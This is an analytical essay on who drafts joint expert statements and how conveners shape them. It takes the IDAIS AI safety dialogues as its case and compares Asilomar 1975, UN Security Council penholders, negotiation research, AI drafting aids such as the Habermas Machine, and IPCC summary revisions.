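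The organisers have also updated the titles next to the names. Someone who signs in an individual capacity has good reason to care which title readers see. The 2023 release lists Karine Perset with no title or employer. The later IDAIS page gives her post at the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, and also, apparently by mistake, an MIT professorship. Heide signed as a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI, but is now listed under Oxford as executive director of the Safe AI Forum.

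Several signatories worked for public bodies when they signed. Ong Chen Hui, who signed in Venice, was a senior executive of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, and two people from CAICT, a Chinese state research academy, signed in Shanghai. IDAIS is a Track II dialogue in form, but the boundary with Track 1.5 isn't sharp.

### Public claims about authorship

In a footnote, the ITU report cites the Oxford statement with nineteen people listed as its authors, including Gleave and Heide. Most likely somebody at the ITU turned a list of signatories into a citation, so the footnote is no evidence about who wrote the text. The nineteen are exactly the signatories in the 2023 release, and from the computer scientist Ed Felten onward, their names follow the order on the organisers' site, apart from Ya-Qin Zhang's. The next footnote cites the Beijing statement and lists the dialogue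 itself as the author.

The announcements of the first four statements are vague about who wrote the statements. In Oxford, "attendees produced" a statement. The discussion in Beijing "culminated" in one, as did the dialogue in Shanghai. In Venice, the discussions "became the basis" of one. These phrases fit equally well whether the participants wrote the text together or the staff wrote it and the participants corrected it.

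Tsinghua made the most specific claim, which concerns the London statement. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that the scientists and governance experts "drafted and signed" the statement over three days. Tsinghua AIR had reported the same in Chinese a week earlier. The two reports match almost sentence for sentence in this passage and the next, so they probably share a source and count as one claim. Each also comes from a signatory's institute, since Yao is dean of IIIS and Zhang founded AIR.

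The Chinese verb is *niding*, which means to draw up or work out. There is no reason to think the claim is false, and it is good evidence that the participants worked on the wording in London. But people can work out a text together from a draft somebody else prepared, and the claim doesn't show whether the participants had such a draft on the first morning.

The Oxford release contains a small hint that the joint statement reflected more than one person's views. In his quotation, Bengio urged developers to demonstrate safety "before training and deploying" their systems. The joint statement calls for this during training and before deployment, which would let a developer start a training run before demonstrating safety. Bengio may have compromised on this point or been speaking loosely to the press.

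Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'* (2024) quotes the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who signed the statement in Beijing and found "remarkable agreement" there on AI safety and the red lines. If he was right, the drafting may have been easy. Who wrote the statement would then matter less for which dangers it named than for the exact limits it set, where a word like "unduly" can decide whether a system has crossed a line.

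### Two English versions of the Venice statement

The best evidence that the Venice statement was edited is in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, where Gardels says he is reporting its three recommendations "in full". Most of his text matches the official statement word for word, but several passages differ.

| Subject | Gardels' version | Official version |
|---|---|---|
| Money for independent safety research | A target of "a third" of AI research and development | "A significant fraction" of global spending |
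| What a safety case must show | A "low probability of harm", shown in a transparent and explainable way | "A quantitative analysis" that would convince the scientific community |
| The international body's role in regulation | Helping with the "eventual auditing" of safety rules | Helping with their "auditing" |

The dates don't show which version came first, but the one in Noema is probably the earlier draft. The signatories in Oxford and Beijing had asked for a third, so a drafter who started from those texts would naturally have kept the figure. The official Chinese translation also matches the official English on all three points. If the Noema version came later, someone put the one-third target back after the translators had finished and then sent the result only to a magazine, which would be odd.

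If so, the last edits weakened some parts of the statement and strengthened others. They removed the number from the funding target but made the definition of a safety case stricter, since a developer would have to provide a quantitative analysis that convinces scientists in general. Dropping "eventual" also makes the auditing sound less distant. The funding change looks like a concession to someone who objected, while the new definition of a safety case looks more like the work of a specialist who found the old one too loose.

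Nobody has said who asked for these changes. A funder might have objected to the figure, or a scientist might have thought it arbitrary. A third of *all* AI research and development is also a much larger demand than it was in 2023, because the money would go into independent funds instead of staying with each developer. The version in Noema shows that at least one person at the co-host had a text different from the one the public now treats as final.

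### The Chinese and English texts

Tsinghua's Venice and London pages label the English text as the original and the Chinese as an official translation. The final drafting was therefore done in English, or at least the organisers treat the English as authoritative. It isn't clear whether the Chinese signatories also approved the translation.

The English and Chinese versions have differed since the first statement. In Oxford, the English version said that AI "may" pose an existential risk in the coming decades, while the Chinese used *jiang*, "will". In the English wording on red lines, developers were asked to show "to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems would not cross them. In the Chinese, developers must prove this to obtain the regulators' *pizhun*, or official permission, which sounds much more like a licence.

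The Chinese translation of "global public good" also changed between meetings. The Oxford text calls AI safety a common interest of the world, *gongtong liyi*. By Venice the translators were using a term closer to the English, *gonggong chanpin*, which economists use for something that benefits everyone whether or not they pay for it. But in the Venice summary of the proposals, the English requires a safety case before a developer deploys a powerful model, and the Chinese leaves out deployment.

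The London texts differ more, and in more important places:

| English | Chinese, in translation |
|---|---|
| "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake | hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives are at stake |
| Some damage is "now likely" | Some damage is now hard to avoid |
| Significant damage is "likely in the coming year" | Significant damage may occur within the coming year |
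| AI-enabled cyberattacks are "already upon us" | AI-enabled cyberattacks are already close at hand |
| Filtering training data "may meaningfully slow" the spread of biological capabilities | Filtering training data can effectively slow it |

The clearest errors are in the figures. Chinese groups large numbers by ten thousand and a hundred million rather than by thousands and millions, so translators can easily lose or gain a zero. Here the sum of money became about ten times smaller and the number of lives about ten times larger. In the other rows, the Chinese version expresses more certainty about some damage and less about significant damage, so neither version is consistently more alarming.

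The footnotes on "non-state actors" are harder to explain as slips. In English the term covers lone individuals, criminal gangs and anyone else outside government who has both the intention and the ability to misuse AI. In Chinese it means groups or individuals who lack government authorisation and have motives such as ideology or money. Suppose an intelligence agency pays a private company to use AI to break into foreign networks. The company arguably counts as a non-state actor under the English footnote, since it is outside government and has both the intention and the ability, but not under the Chinese one, because a government authorised the work.

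That difference in scope matters in a statement that asks states to unite against non-state actors. The two notes share so little that one is very unlikely to be a translation of the other. The Chinese note may translate an older English footnote that the drafters later replaced, or someone may have written it separately for Chinese readers. No public record shows which happened, and the difference is not evidence that anyone meant to mislead.

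A bilingual reader who compared the finished texts line by line would have noticed the figures within minutes, so either nobody did this or someone changed one of the texts afterwards. Tsinghua AIR posted both on 27 May, more than five weeks after the meeting, so there was time for a final check. On that page, the Chinese text also runs the last two biological priorities together into one bullet point, which may be only a formatting mistake. Many of the signatories could have read both versions, but people who sign a long statement presumably assume that the secretariat has compared them.

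### First drafts, comments, refusals and officials

The organisers' accounts leave out who prepared the first drafts, but the timetable gives some indication. In Beijing, the participants spent the first day presenting research agendas and discussing possible regulation. By the second day they had a proposal with red lines to show to officials, and the finished statement is about 600 words long. In Venice, the group wrote a text of more than a thousand words in the first half of a three-day event. The London statement is longer still, and someone must have looked up the findings it includes from controlled studies of how far AI helps people with virology.

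A few people could write any of these statements overnight, but it's more likely that somebody brought a draft, or at least an outline and some evidence. The obvious candidates are the staff of the Safe AI Forum, whose policy researchers signed in Venice and Shanghai. Scientists among the participants could also have written the draft, alone or with the staff. Heide led a delegation to Tsinghua in March 2026, a month before the London meeting, and discussed AI safety with Yao and others there. The visit was a chance to consult a convener about the statement, but Tsinghua IIIS describes it only as an academic exchange.

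The earlier statements could also serve as a first draft of the later ones. Six people appear on all four of the organisers' lists from Oxford to Shanghai: Bengio, Yao, Russell, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, Gleave and Heide. They would have known which sentences participants had already debated and kept. A newcomer in Venice had to decide whether to question a reference to red lines that many colleagues had signed in March.

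The organisers have not released the comments on any draft. The Noema version is the only public text that lets a reader compare what the group considered with what it signed. Readers therefore cannot tell whether Chinese and Western participants objected to different things, or how often the penholder accepted a change.

Refusals to sign are just as hard to trace, partly because the lists are unreliable. The IDAIS page names Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, as a prominent attendee of the Shanghai meeting that his laboratory co-hosted. Two of his researchers signed the statement, but he isn't listed as a signatory. He may have declined, left after opening the meeting, or been omitted by mistake.

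A signatory list may leave out someone who signed. Ya-Qin Zhang helped to convene the Venice meeting and attended it, but he isn't on the organisers' list of Venice signatories. FAR.AI's page on the *International Dialogues on AI Safety* does include him. It also lists McGurk as an Oxford signatory, but the original release doesn't. A missing name is therefore weak evidence of dissent, and without a full list of participants nobody can count how many people declined to sign.

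The organisers have been more open about officials, at least about meetings held after a text existed. The Beijing group presented its red lines to senior Chinese officials on 11 March 2024, and FAR.AI reported that the officials were enthusiastic. The announcement came out on 17 March, and the press covered the statement that week. In Shanghai the scientists again presented their statement to senior Chinese officials, and also to technology executives. The policymakers who saw the Venice text were guests at the meeting.

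Nothing in these accounts suggests that any government approved a statement, and showing one to officials is different from asking for their permission. But the accounts don't say whether participants consulted their governments beforehand, or whether the Beijing text changed in the six days between the presentation and the announcement. If an official had asked for softer wording on 12 March and the group had agreed, the public would have seen only the revised version.

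## By what choices does a convener shape the text?

A convener can usually get a particular sentence into a joint statement without overruling anyone. Much of the content depends on decisions that seem administrative, such as whom to invite and when to end the last session.

### Seven choices

The convener first decides whom to invite. Suppose fifteen of the forty experts on a question would support a licensing law for AI developers. If the convener invites ten of those fifteen and no one else, the group can unanimously call for licensing without anyone compromising. Few conveners would choose so crudely, but reasonable criteria can have a milder version of the same effect. Guest and colleagues advise organisers to pick people who will engage constructively, such as those keen to work with others on AI safety. This probably improves the meetings, but it also tends to leave out experts who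 think the risks are exaggerated, so nobody tests the consensus against their objections.

The agenda determines which subjects participants prepare for, and a subject that nobody has prepared for rarely gets more than a sentence. For the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" from the most capable systems. The first edition had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The narrower scope let the writers leave out these subjects without having to persuade any reviewer that the subjects were unimportant.

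If the only background paper on self-copying AI treats it as a cybersecurity problem, the group will probably talk about passwords and network access. A paper on loss of control would get the same people talking about how to shut a system down.

Whoever writes the first draft has an advantage because people notice a bad sentence more easily than a missing one. If the draft omits military AI, a participant who wants it included has to propose text, find support and take up the group's time, while those who want it left out don't have to do anything.

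The penholder then sorts the comments. If one participant wants "must" and another wants "may", the penholder can keep "should", the penholder's own original wording. The penholder can also make a change without asking the group by calling it "editorial", or turn down a comment without discussion by calling the point "settled".

A chair can shape the text by choosing when to end discussion, because the wording on the screen at that point usually stands. If the chair leaves a contested paragraph until the last ten minutes, its critics have little chance to change it.

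Finally, the convener announces the result. Headlines may mention only one of a statement's nine recommendations, and the convener can influence which. An announcement can also change what readers think the group agreed to. For example, FAR.AI's summary of the Beijing red lines was broader than the text.

### Asilomar, 1975

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect people. In July 1974 a committee under Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, asked scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments and proposed an international meeting. Berg also chaired the committee that organised the meeting, held at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Hurlbut notes in *Taking responsibility* (2025) that people still hold it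 up as a model of how scientists can govern themselves.

Berg asked for suggestions but chose the final list of invitees himself, according to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, count 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from other countries and 21 journalists. Matthew Meselson, an expert on both bacterial genetics and biological weapons, was not there. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* reports that Berg's archive doesn't appear to mention him as a possible participant. Weapons were not among the five subjects on the programme either, so the committee could leave them out of its statement without arguing against anyone.

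Working groups were supposed to bring draft papers. The group on plasmids, small rings of bacterial DNA that can carry genes between bacteria, arrived with a long and strict set of proposals. The group on animal viruses had misunderstood the timetable and wrote its two-page paper the evening before the conference. The second page was a dissent by one member, Andrew Lewis. Participants could not absorb all of the plasmid paper in the time available, but Fredrickson says it later became a template for the recommendations of a US government advisory committee. Preparing early gave the plasmid group influence even though many listeners disliked its proposals.

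The organisers also decided what would get the participants' attention. In an open letter, the activist group Science for the People asked for public involvement and a longer pause in the experiments. Participants received copies on the third morning but never formally discussed the letter. That evening, lawyers invited by the organisers described the lawsuits and regulation that scientists might face. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to unite and show that they could finish what they had begun.

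The organising committee worked through the night on a provisional statement and handed out copies at 8:30 the next morning, with a deadline of noon. Participants immediately asked how they could change the wording and whether they would vote on each paragraph. Berg said he preferred to find consensus more informally. Sydney Brenner, another committee member, nevertheless forced a vote on whether work should resume with safeguards, and an overwhelming majority agreed. Agreeing on the details was harder, and one person shouted that the committee had "prostituted" his working group's statement.

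As the lunch bell rang, Berg asked for a show of hands on the whole text as a provisional statement. Stanley Cohen, who had helped to develop the technique, protested that he couldn't support something without seeing its wording. An observer counted about four hands against. Fredrickson names five: James Watson, Joshua Lederberg, Cohen, and two others who later said they had also voted no.

Time's *DOOMSDAY* reports that the participants "readily accepted" the recommendations, and Berg and colleagues call the acceptance nearly unanimous. The vote count supports both accounts, but it doesn't show how many people voted yes despite reservations because they had run out of time.

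Participants had agreed that the committee would redraft the statement for publication to reflect the discussion, the votes and any letters that arrived afterwards. On 9 April, six weeks later, Berg (1975) sent the committee a new version and asked for comments. He had reworked the third section, which he called "the meat of the statement", from a draft by two colleagues. The committee planned to send the statement to participants once the National Academy of Sciences had approved it, too late for them to change it. The Academy approved it on 20 May.

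There is no sign that the committee abused this freedom. It dropped one section partly because the participants had not discussed it, and put its own proposal for monitoring compliance in a separate appendix. Fredrickson, who ran the US National Institutes of Health in the years after the conference, considers the final statement a fair description of the consensus. The committee did make one slip in its own favour when it reported that participants debated "each section" of the provisional text, since the same report mentions the section they never discussed.

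The day after the conference, before anyone could revise the overnight draft, a new government committee adopted it as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

Asilomar is a weaker guide to meetings between rival states. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) contrasts it with the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty that states negotiated and that came into force a month later. The rivals at Asilomar were specialties within one profession, each afraid that outsiders would restrict its research. They all wanted to resume work and to show that scientists could regulate themselves. A few Soviet scientists attended, and their spokesman said that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. Berg could proceed despite four or five dissenters because nobody had to sign and no national group had a veto.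 If the dissenters had been the whole Soviet delegation, the text would have been useless as a statement by both sides.

### Campaign texts and chairs' reports

The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, published in September 2025, worked in the opposite order. They wrote a text, tested its message on some early signatories, and then collected names. In an online discussion after the launch, a reader regretted that the call didn't mention extinction. One organiser replied that they had hesitated over the word for a long time and had deliberately not built the message around it, because most heads of state and organisations would have refused to sign if they had. They wrote instead about losing "meaningful human control", which they considered an earlier step in most of the worst scenarios, including extinction.

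In this case, people who had not joined still influenced the text, because the organisers anticipated their objections. The organiser didn't name any leader who had refused, so it is hard to tell whether they would have objected, though they may well have. Several other readers also preferred the language of control because it sounded less speculative to people outside the field.

A signature means something different on a campaign text than on a workshop text. People asked to sign a campaign text can read the final wording before they decide, which Cohen could not do at Asilomar. But most of them have no part in the argument that produced it, and the campaign can ask other people if they decline. In a workshop, someone who dislikes a sentence can explain why and perhaps change the others' minds. A long list of names under a campaign text is therefore good evidence that many people accept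 it, but not that they would have arrived at it together.

The *International AI Safety Report* does not require agreement. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, has "ultimate responsibility" for it, and the writers have full discretion over the content. The reviewers include a panel from more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China. The writers use the reviewers' comments "where appropriate", so a government's nominee can object to a paragraph but can't block it.

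In return, the nominee doesn't have to defend the paragraph. Bengio and colleagues state that the report doesn't necessarily represent the views of anyone involved, even the chair. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, two of the IDAIS conveners, are among its senior advisers. They can improve the report without the commitment they make when they sign an IDAIS statement. But nobody can cite the report as an agreement between Chinese and Western experts.

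### Tallberg's theory of chairs

In *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations* (2006), the political scientist Jonas Tallberg argues that governments accept powerful chairs because they need someone to manage the agenda, broker compromises and speak for the group to outsiders. In his account, the agenda gets overcrowded in talks among many states and governments hide what they would accept, so they can miss a deal that all of them would prefer.

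These tasks give the chair private information, because governments say in confidence what they could accept, and a secretariat adds expertise on the subject and the rules. They also give the chair control over procedure, including the power to set the order of business, decide who speaks, choose between rival proposals and a single text, and summarize what the group has agreed. A chair can use these advantages to find an agreement that leaves everyone better off. If several such agreements exist, Tallberg expects the chair to steer the group toward the one closest to the chair's own preference. In a companion study, Tallberg found support for the theory in two sets of European Union negotiations that Germany and France chaired.

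A chair has less room to choose among agreements when everyone has to consent than under majority voting, because fewer agreements are possible. States can also limit the chair's power by rotating the position or electing someone from a country with moderate or weak views on the subject.

Conveners of unofficial meetings have most of the chair's advantages, since they often interview participants beforehand and usually set the timetable. But the need for consensus limits them less. In Tallberg's theory the states appoint the chair, whereas the convener of a Track II dialogue picks the participants and can make agreement easier by not inviting the person most likely to prevent it.

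An unofficial convener most resembles the permanent staff of an international organisation, whom states sometimes appoint as chairs. Tallberg expects such officials to promote their organisation's ideals and so favour the most ambitious parties on each issue. By analogy, an organisation that exists to reduce AI risks may treat Chinese and Western participants equally but favour those on both sides who want stricter rules.

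Tallberg also sets out a rival theory, in which chairs mostly try to behave as people think a chair should. They gain influence through trust and good arguments, and lose it if they seem partial. Unofficial dialogues have few formal rules, so this theory probably better explains the limits on conveners, while the first better explains what they can do.

### Penholders at the UN Security Council

At the UN Security Council, the "penholder" on a subject is the member that drafts the Council's texts and leads the talks about them. France, Britain and the United States hold or share this role on 34 of the Council's 45 active agenda items, according to Security Council Report's *The Security Council and the Power of the Pen* (2026).

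A penholder often shows an early draft to the other permanent members before the ten elected members see it. The elected members have complained about this for years, since the permanent members may already have agreed on the text by then. Negotiations typically take two or three weeks from the first full draft to the vote. Penholders say they want to allow enough time, but Security Council Report notes that they may see a long timetable as a tactical disadvantage because it lets others raise difficult issues. Members are under even more pressure to settle when a peace mission's mandate is about to expire.

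The convener of an unofficial dialogue can put pressure on participants by choosing who sees the draft first and by setting a deadline. If three famous participants have approved a draft before the other twenty see it, a junior colleague will find it awkward to object. A press conference on the last afternoon can create the same pressure as an expiring Security Council mandate, but missing it matters much less. A peace mission may have to close if the Council agrees on nothing, whereas a workshop may still have been useful without a statement. Participants can therefore hold out for longer than diplomats can.

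On the other hand, professors at a three-day meeting can't easily write a rival draft, because they lack the staff and time, whereas any member of the UN Security Council may circulate one. In February 2025, for example, China and Pakistan circulated a draft on the UN mission in Afghanistan, and South Korea and the United States answered with their own the next day. China, which held the Council's presidency that month, then led the merging of the two drafts. A convener's control of the draft is therefore more secure than a penholder's.

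Drafting also has a disadvantage, because the drafter has to weaken its own demands to reach a compromise. This is partly why the Council's three African members have sometimes preferred to advise the penholder from behind the scenes. Participants in an unofficial dialogue may let the convener draft for the same reason.

### What limits a convener

A participant's strongest protection is to refuse to sign, which works best for someone whose signature the convener needs. If only two Chinese experts attend, either can insist on a change, because a statement with one Chinese name would hardly count as joint. One of fifteen Western professors has much less leverage.

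A co-host from the other side can demand to see the draft before the group does. In 2011, the United States and Russia wrote competing Security Council drafts about the UN force that monitors the ceasefire between Israel and Syria. They merged the texts and have drafted the renewals together ever since, even while they disagreed about the Syrian civil war. But co-hosting doesn't guarantee a share of the drafting. Some elected members of the Council are joint drafters in name only, because the permanent member they work with has more staff and does most of the work. Chinese institutions have co-hosted two IDAIS meetings, but no public account explains their part in writing the statements.

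Governments can also restrain a convener without attending. In late 1974 Berg sent the European Molecular Biology Organization a list of possible Western European participants and asked how many it could pay for. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* reports that the intergovernmental body behind it set aside about $6,000, and that the European delegation later reported to the body's member governments. A convener whose participants depend on official money, or have to explain themselves at home, has good reason to leave out sentences that would embarrass them.

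The convener also needs participants to come back, and those who return can compare the published statement with what they remember. Guest and colleagues recommend funding from non-partisan sources so that nobody suspects a bias toward either country. Reputation is a weaker check on choices that participants are less likely to notice. They will resent a sentence added after the meeting, but they may never wonder why a subject was missing from the agenda.

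### Service or control

Conveners can fairly reply that drafting is a service, since someone has to do the tedious work of turning the participants' remarks into sentences. When participants at Asilomar questioned the overnight draft, a committee member answered that it reflected what the conference seemed to have agreed so far. Tallberg's first theory partly supports this reply, because it holds that states give chairs these powers because they need the help. But the theory also predicts that chairs will use the same powers to serve their own interests, so a convener can provide a service and still control part of the outcome.

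The finished statement can't show how much of each took place. A useful record would include:

- the convener's notes from conversations before the meeting
- the first draft, with its date and author
- every comment, with the penholder's response and a reason for each refusal
- the version on the screen when discussion closed
- all later changes, and who approved them.

The record could label participants by letter, and perhaps by side, to protect their anonymity, although in a small group colleagues might still guess who was who.

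If the convener drafted mainly as a service to the participants, the text should move toward what they asked for, including changes the convener disliked, and the reasons for refusing changes should apply equally to both sides. A central demand that no participant had raised would suggest that the convener controlled the text, as would a pattern of rejecting one side's comments as "already settled". If the draft hardly changes, the convener may have ignored the comments, or may have listened so carefully beforehand that few were necessary. Notes from the earlier conversations can help distinguish between these explanations.

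Asilomar comes closer to this standard than most meetings. The US National Library of Medicine holds the committee's report, Berg's memo of 9 April and a working draft of the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, so historians can follow some of the changes made after the vote. The organisers also recorded the sessions on seven reels of tape. They had promised participants that they would use the recordings only as an archive, and they asked the Academy to keep the tapes and forbid copying.

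## Does it matter who drafts? What experiments and comparisons of texts have found

No experiment appears to have varied who drafts a real Track II statement. Asking one group of rivals to finish two penholders' drafts based on the same notes would not be a clean test, because working on the first draft would affect how they argued over the second. A researcher could instead assign penholders at random across dozens of meetings, but few conveners would allow this. The evidence is therefore indirect, and comes from strangers who discussed politics online, mock negotiations, people who wrote with a biased AI assistant, and climate reports that governments edit line by line.

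### A machine that drafts for the group

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues came closest to such a test in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They built an AI system that writes a group's statement for it, and named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions. More than 5,700 people in the UK took part.

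A group of about five people gets a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each member privately writes a short opinion. One language model turns the opinions into sixteen possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system returns the winner of a simulated election in which every member has an equal vote. The members rank several of these winners and privately criticise the one they like best, and the system uses their criticism to write new versions. This is much like the single-text procedure, except that nobody has to accept or reject the final statement.

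To compare the machine with human drafters, the researchers recruited another 75 groups and picked one person in each at random to act as mediator. They trained the mediators and promised them a bonus for every statement the group preferred. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly, even after the researchers adjusted for their greater length.

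The gap is modest and mostly reflects differences in skill. The mediators were amateurs who earned a bonus for pleasing the group, whereas a convener may care a great deal about what the statement says. Even with the bonus, outside raters thought the human statements somewhat more likely to reflect the writer's personal opinion, which is the study's one hint about the role of drafters' own views.

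Criticism seems to have mattered at least as much as the choice of drafter. In three sets of groups that worked only with the machine, members preferred the revised statement to the first one in 64 to 68% of cases. The researchers also showed another 50 groups revisions from a machine that had been given their criticism and from one that hadn't. These groups preferred the former, so the preference for revised statements wasn't just due to the effort members had already put in. The human mediators never got a round of criticism, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have done with one.

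The criticism helped minorities in particular. On average, 29% of a group held the minority view. Software placed each text on a scale from "no" to "yes", and by this measure the first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, equal to their share of the group. After the criticism, the weight rose to 0.36.

The members' views also moved closer. Tessler and colleagues measured the gap between the share of a group that agreed with a position and the share that disagreed, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. The score rose by about eight points on average, and in one set of groups the share that was unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions didn't converge. But the researchers found similar convergence in the rounds that the human mediator won, so the effect may come from having any mediator write a common text.

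Although the revised texts gave the minority extra weight, people moved toward the majority more often than toward the minority. Rivals might find this hard to accept. If the convener of a Track II meeting invites seven people from one side and three from the other, a text that weights everyone equally will favour the larger delegation.

### Critics, follow-up work and diplomacy

Tessler and colleagues repeated the exercise with a representative sample of 200 people from the UK and got similar results. Much of the later discussion is about what such a machine should be designed to achieve. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises two objections from 2025. Volpe argues that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never made consensus the goal. Palomo Hernández points out that the choices of target, training data and voting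 rule each build in a view of what deliberation is for.

Both objections apply to human penholders as well. A penholder who wants as many signatures as possible has also chosen a target, usually without saying so. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human ones, which is some evidence against the plausible idea that a drafter who aims for approval will write something bland.

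The machine also doesn't have to produce a single shared view. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), "common ground" can include things that people accept for the sake of the conversation without believing them. It can also be a statement that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, similar to how the Joint Working Group handled the border.

Tessler and colleagues list diplomatic negotiations and conflict resolution among the possible uses, but they tested neither. Some secretariats have probably started using AI for drafting, since *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) says that hundreds of millions of people draft or refine text with it. The 56% figure may understate what a machine could do now, because the Habermas Machine ran on a language model from 2022, and its makers expected a larger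 one with the same training to do better.

Even if a machine wrote better drafts, the problem of trust would remain. Chinese participants could reasonably ask who trained an American company's model and on what data, and American participants could ask the same about a Chinese one. The machine also talks to each person separately, and Tessler and colleagues concede that this gives up the chance to build relationships, which Kelman saw as much of the point of meeting.

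*Habermolt* (2026) proposes going further by letting AI representatives deliberate for people, who otherwise have to keep reading and writing as the discussion develops. That would spare busy scientists many emails, but anyone who signs a statement in their own name should at least have read it.

### Is a first draft like a first offer?

A first draft resembles the opening offer in a negotiation, because everyone else reacts to it. Galinsky and Mussweiler reported in 2001 that making the first offer in a simple sale leads to a better deal. The usual explanation is anchoring, in which people either start from the first number they hear and adjust too little, or hear the number and then think of reasons why it might be right.

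Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues (2025), in *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations*, pooled 90 studies with 16,334 participants. Negotiators who made the first offer did better than those who moved second, by 0.42 standard deviations, which would put the average first mover ahead of about two thirds of second movers. Ambitious first offers brought better results than moderate ones, by 1.14 standard deviations, but they also led to fewer deals and left the other side less satisfied, by about 0.4 standard deviations in each case.

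There are good reasons to doubt that a penholder gets an advantage of 0.42. Studies with striking results are easier to publish, and two of Petrowsky and colleagues' corrections for this cut the figure to 0.10 and −0.03, with wide margins of error. The advantage was also 0.55 in negotiations over one issue but only 0.21 in those over three or more, where it could easily be zero, though there were too few complex negotiations to be confident of the difference. Still, a joint statement covers many issues and usually doesn't set a price, so these experiments are weak evidence that drafting first gives an advantage.

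The comparison works better for the few numbers in the statements, such as the third of AI research budgets that the IDAIS group in Oxford wanted developers to spend on safety. If that figure was in the first draft, someone who would have suggested 10% on their own might have felt that 25% was a bold request. But unlike a buyer in a mock sale, a drafting group can delete a number altogether, as the Venice group apparently did.

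In two further experiments, Petrowsky and colleagues had 2,121 people act as buyers responding to a seller's offer. High offers led to higher counteroffers, mainly because they made buyers think about the purchase's good points. High offers also made buyers angry, which led them to expect the talks to fail. A neutral party's draft might influence counteroffers in the same way but cause less anger and pessimism, since no rival wrote it, although neither experiment included a neutral party.

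Nearly all the pooled results come from laboratories, classrooms or written scenarios. Max Bazerman of Harvard Business School thinks participants in such studies may be more eager to agree than real negotiators, according to the Program on Negotiation's *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations*. If so, a one-sided first draft is riskier for a convener than the experiments suggest, because participants who resent it can leave without agreeing.

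### Writing with a biased assistant

A penholder also supplies sentences that others are free to change, and experiments with AI writing assistants come closer to this situation. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side.

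People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good. The critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. The opinions in the posts shifted by about 0.5 standard deviations. In a survey afterwards, the writers' own opinions had also shifted, by about 0.2 standard deviations. Of those with the favourable assistant, 45% said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone.

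Haste explains only part of this. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and the posts of those who took four to six minutes still shifted by 0.34 standard deviations. Most participants didn't notice the bias. The suggestions seemed unbalanced to 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant and 30% of those who disagreed with it.

Participants who share the convener's opinions are the worst people for a penholder to ask whether a draft is balanced. Those who disagree most with the convener are better judges, but far from reliable.

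A newer paper, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, reports two experiments with 2,582 people, in which participants' attitudes again moved toward the assistant's position. Scientific American reports that this happened even to people who used none of the suggested text, and that warning participants about the bias, before or after, didn't help. Mor Naaman of Cornell worked on both this research and the 2023 study, so the newer paper isn't an independent replication.

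If the result carries over to dialogues, telling participants that the convener wrote the first draft isn't enough to remove the draft's influence. Replacing the convener with a supposedly neutral drafter won't remove it either. As *Reactive Writers* (2026) points out, any assistant has to choose which framings, examples and arguments to offer, and so does any secretariat.

The effect is probably smaller among experts, though. Jakesch and colleagues chose social media as the topic partly because few people have entrenched views about it. Many Britons do have entrenched views about Brexit, and opinions didn't shift when the Habermas Machine's groups discussed it. Someone who has spent twenty years on arms control is unlikely to change their mind about verification because of a well-placed sentence, but they might still accept it in a joint statement.

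### When governments edit the scientists' draft

In all these experiments the drafter keeps control of the text, but scientists who draft for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) have to give up the final say. They write a summary of each report for policymakers and revise it after governments send written comments. The governments then meet and go through it sentence by sentence, and everything requires consensus. The scientists still propose the new wording, and the summary has to stay consistent with the full report.

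Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, compared the drafts of eight summaries with the approved versions. All eight grew, by 17% to 53%. The 2014 summary on cutting emissions grew by 27%, but it lost three figures and ten further panels that grouped countries' emissions by region or income. Its section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233.

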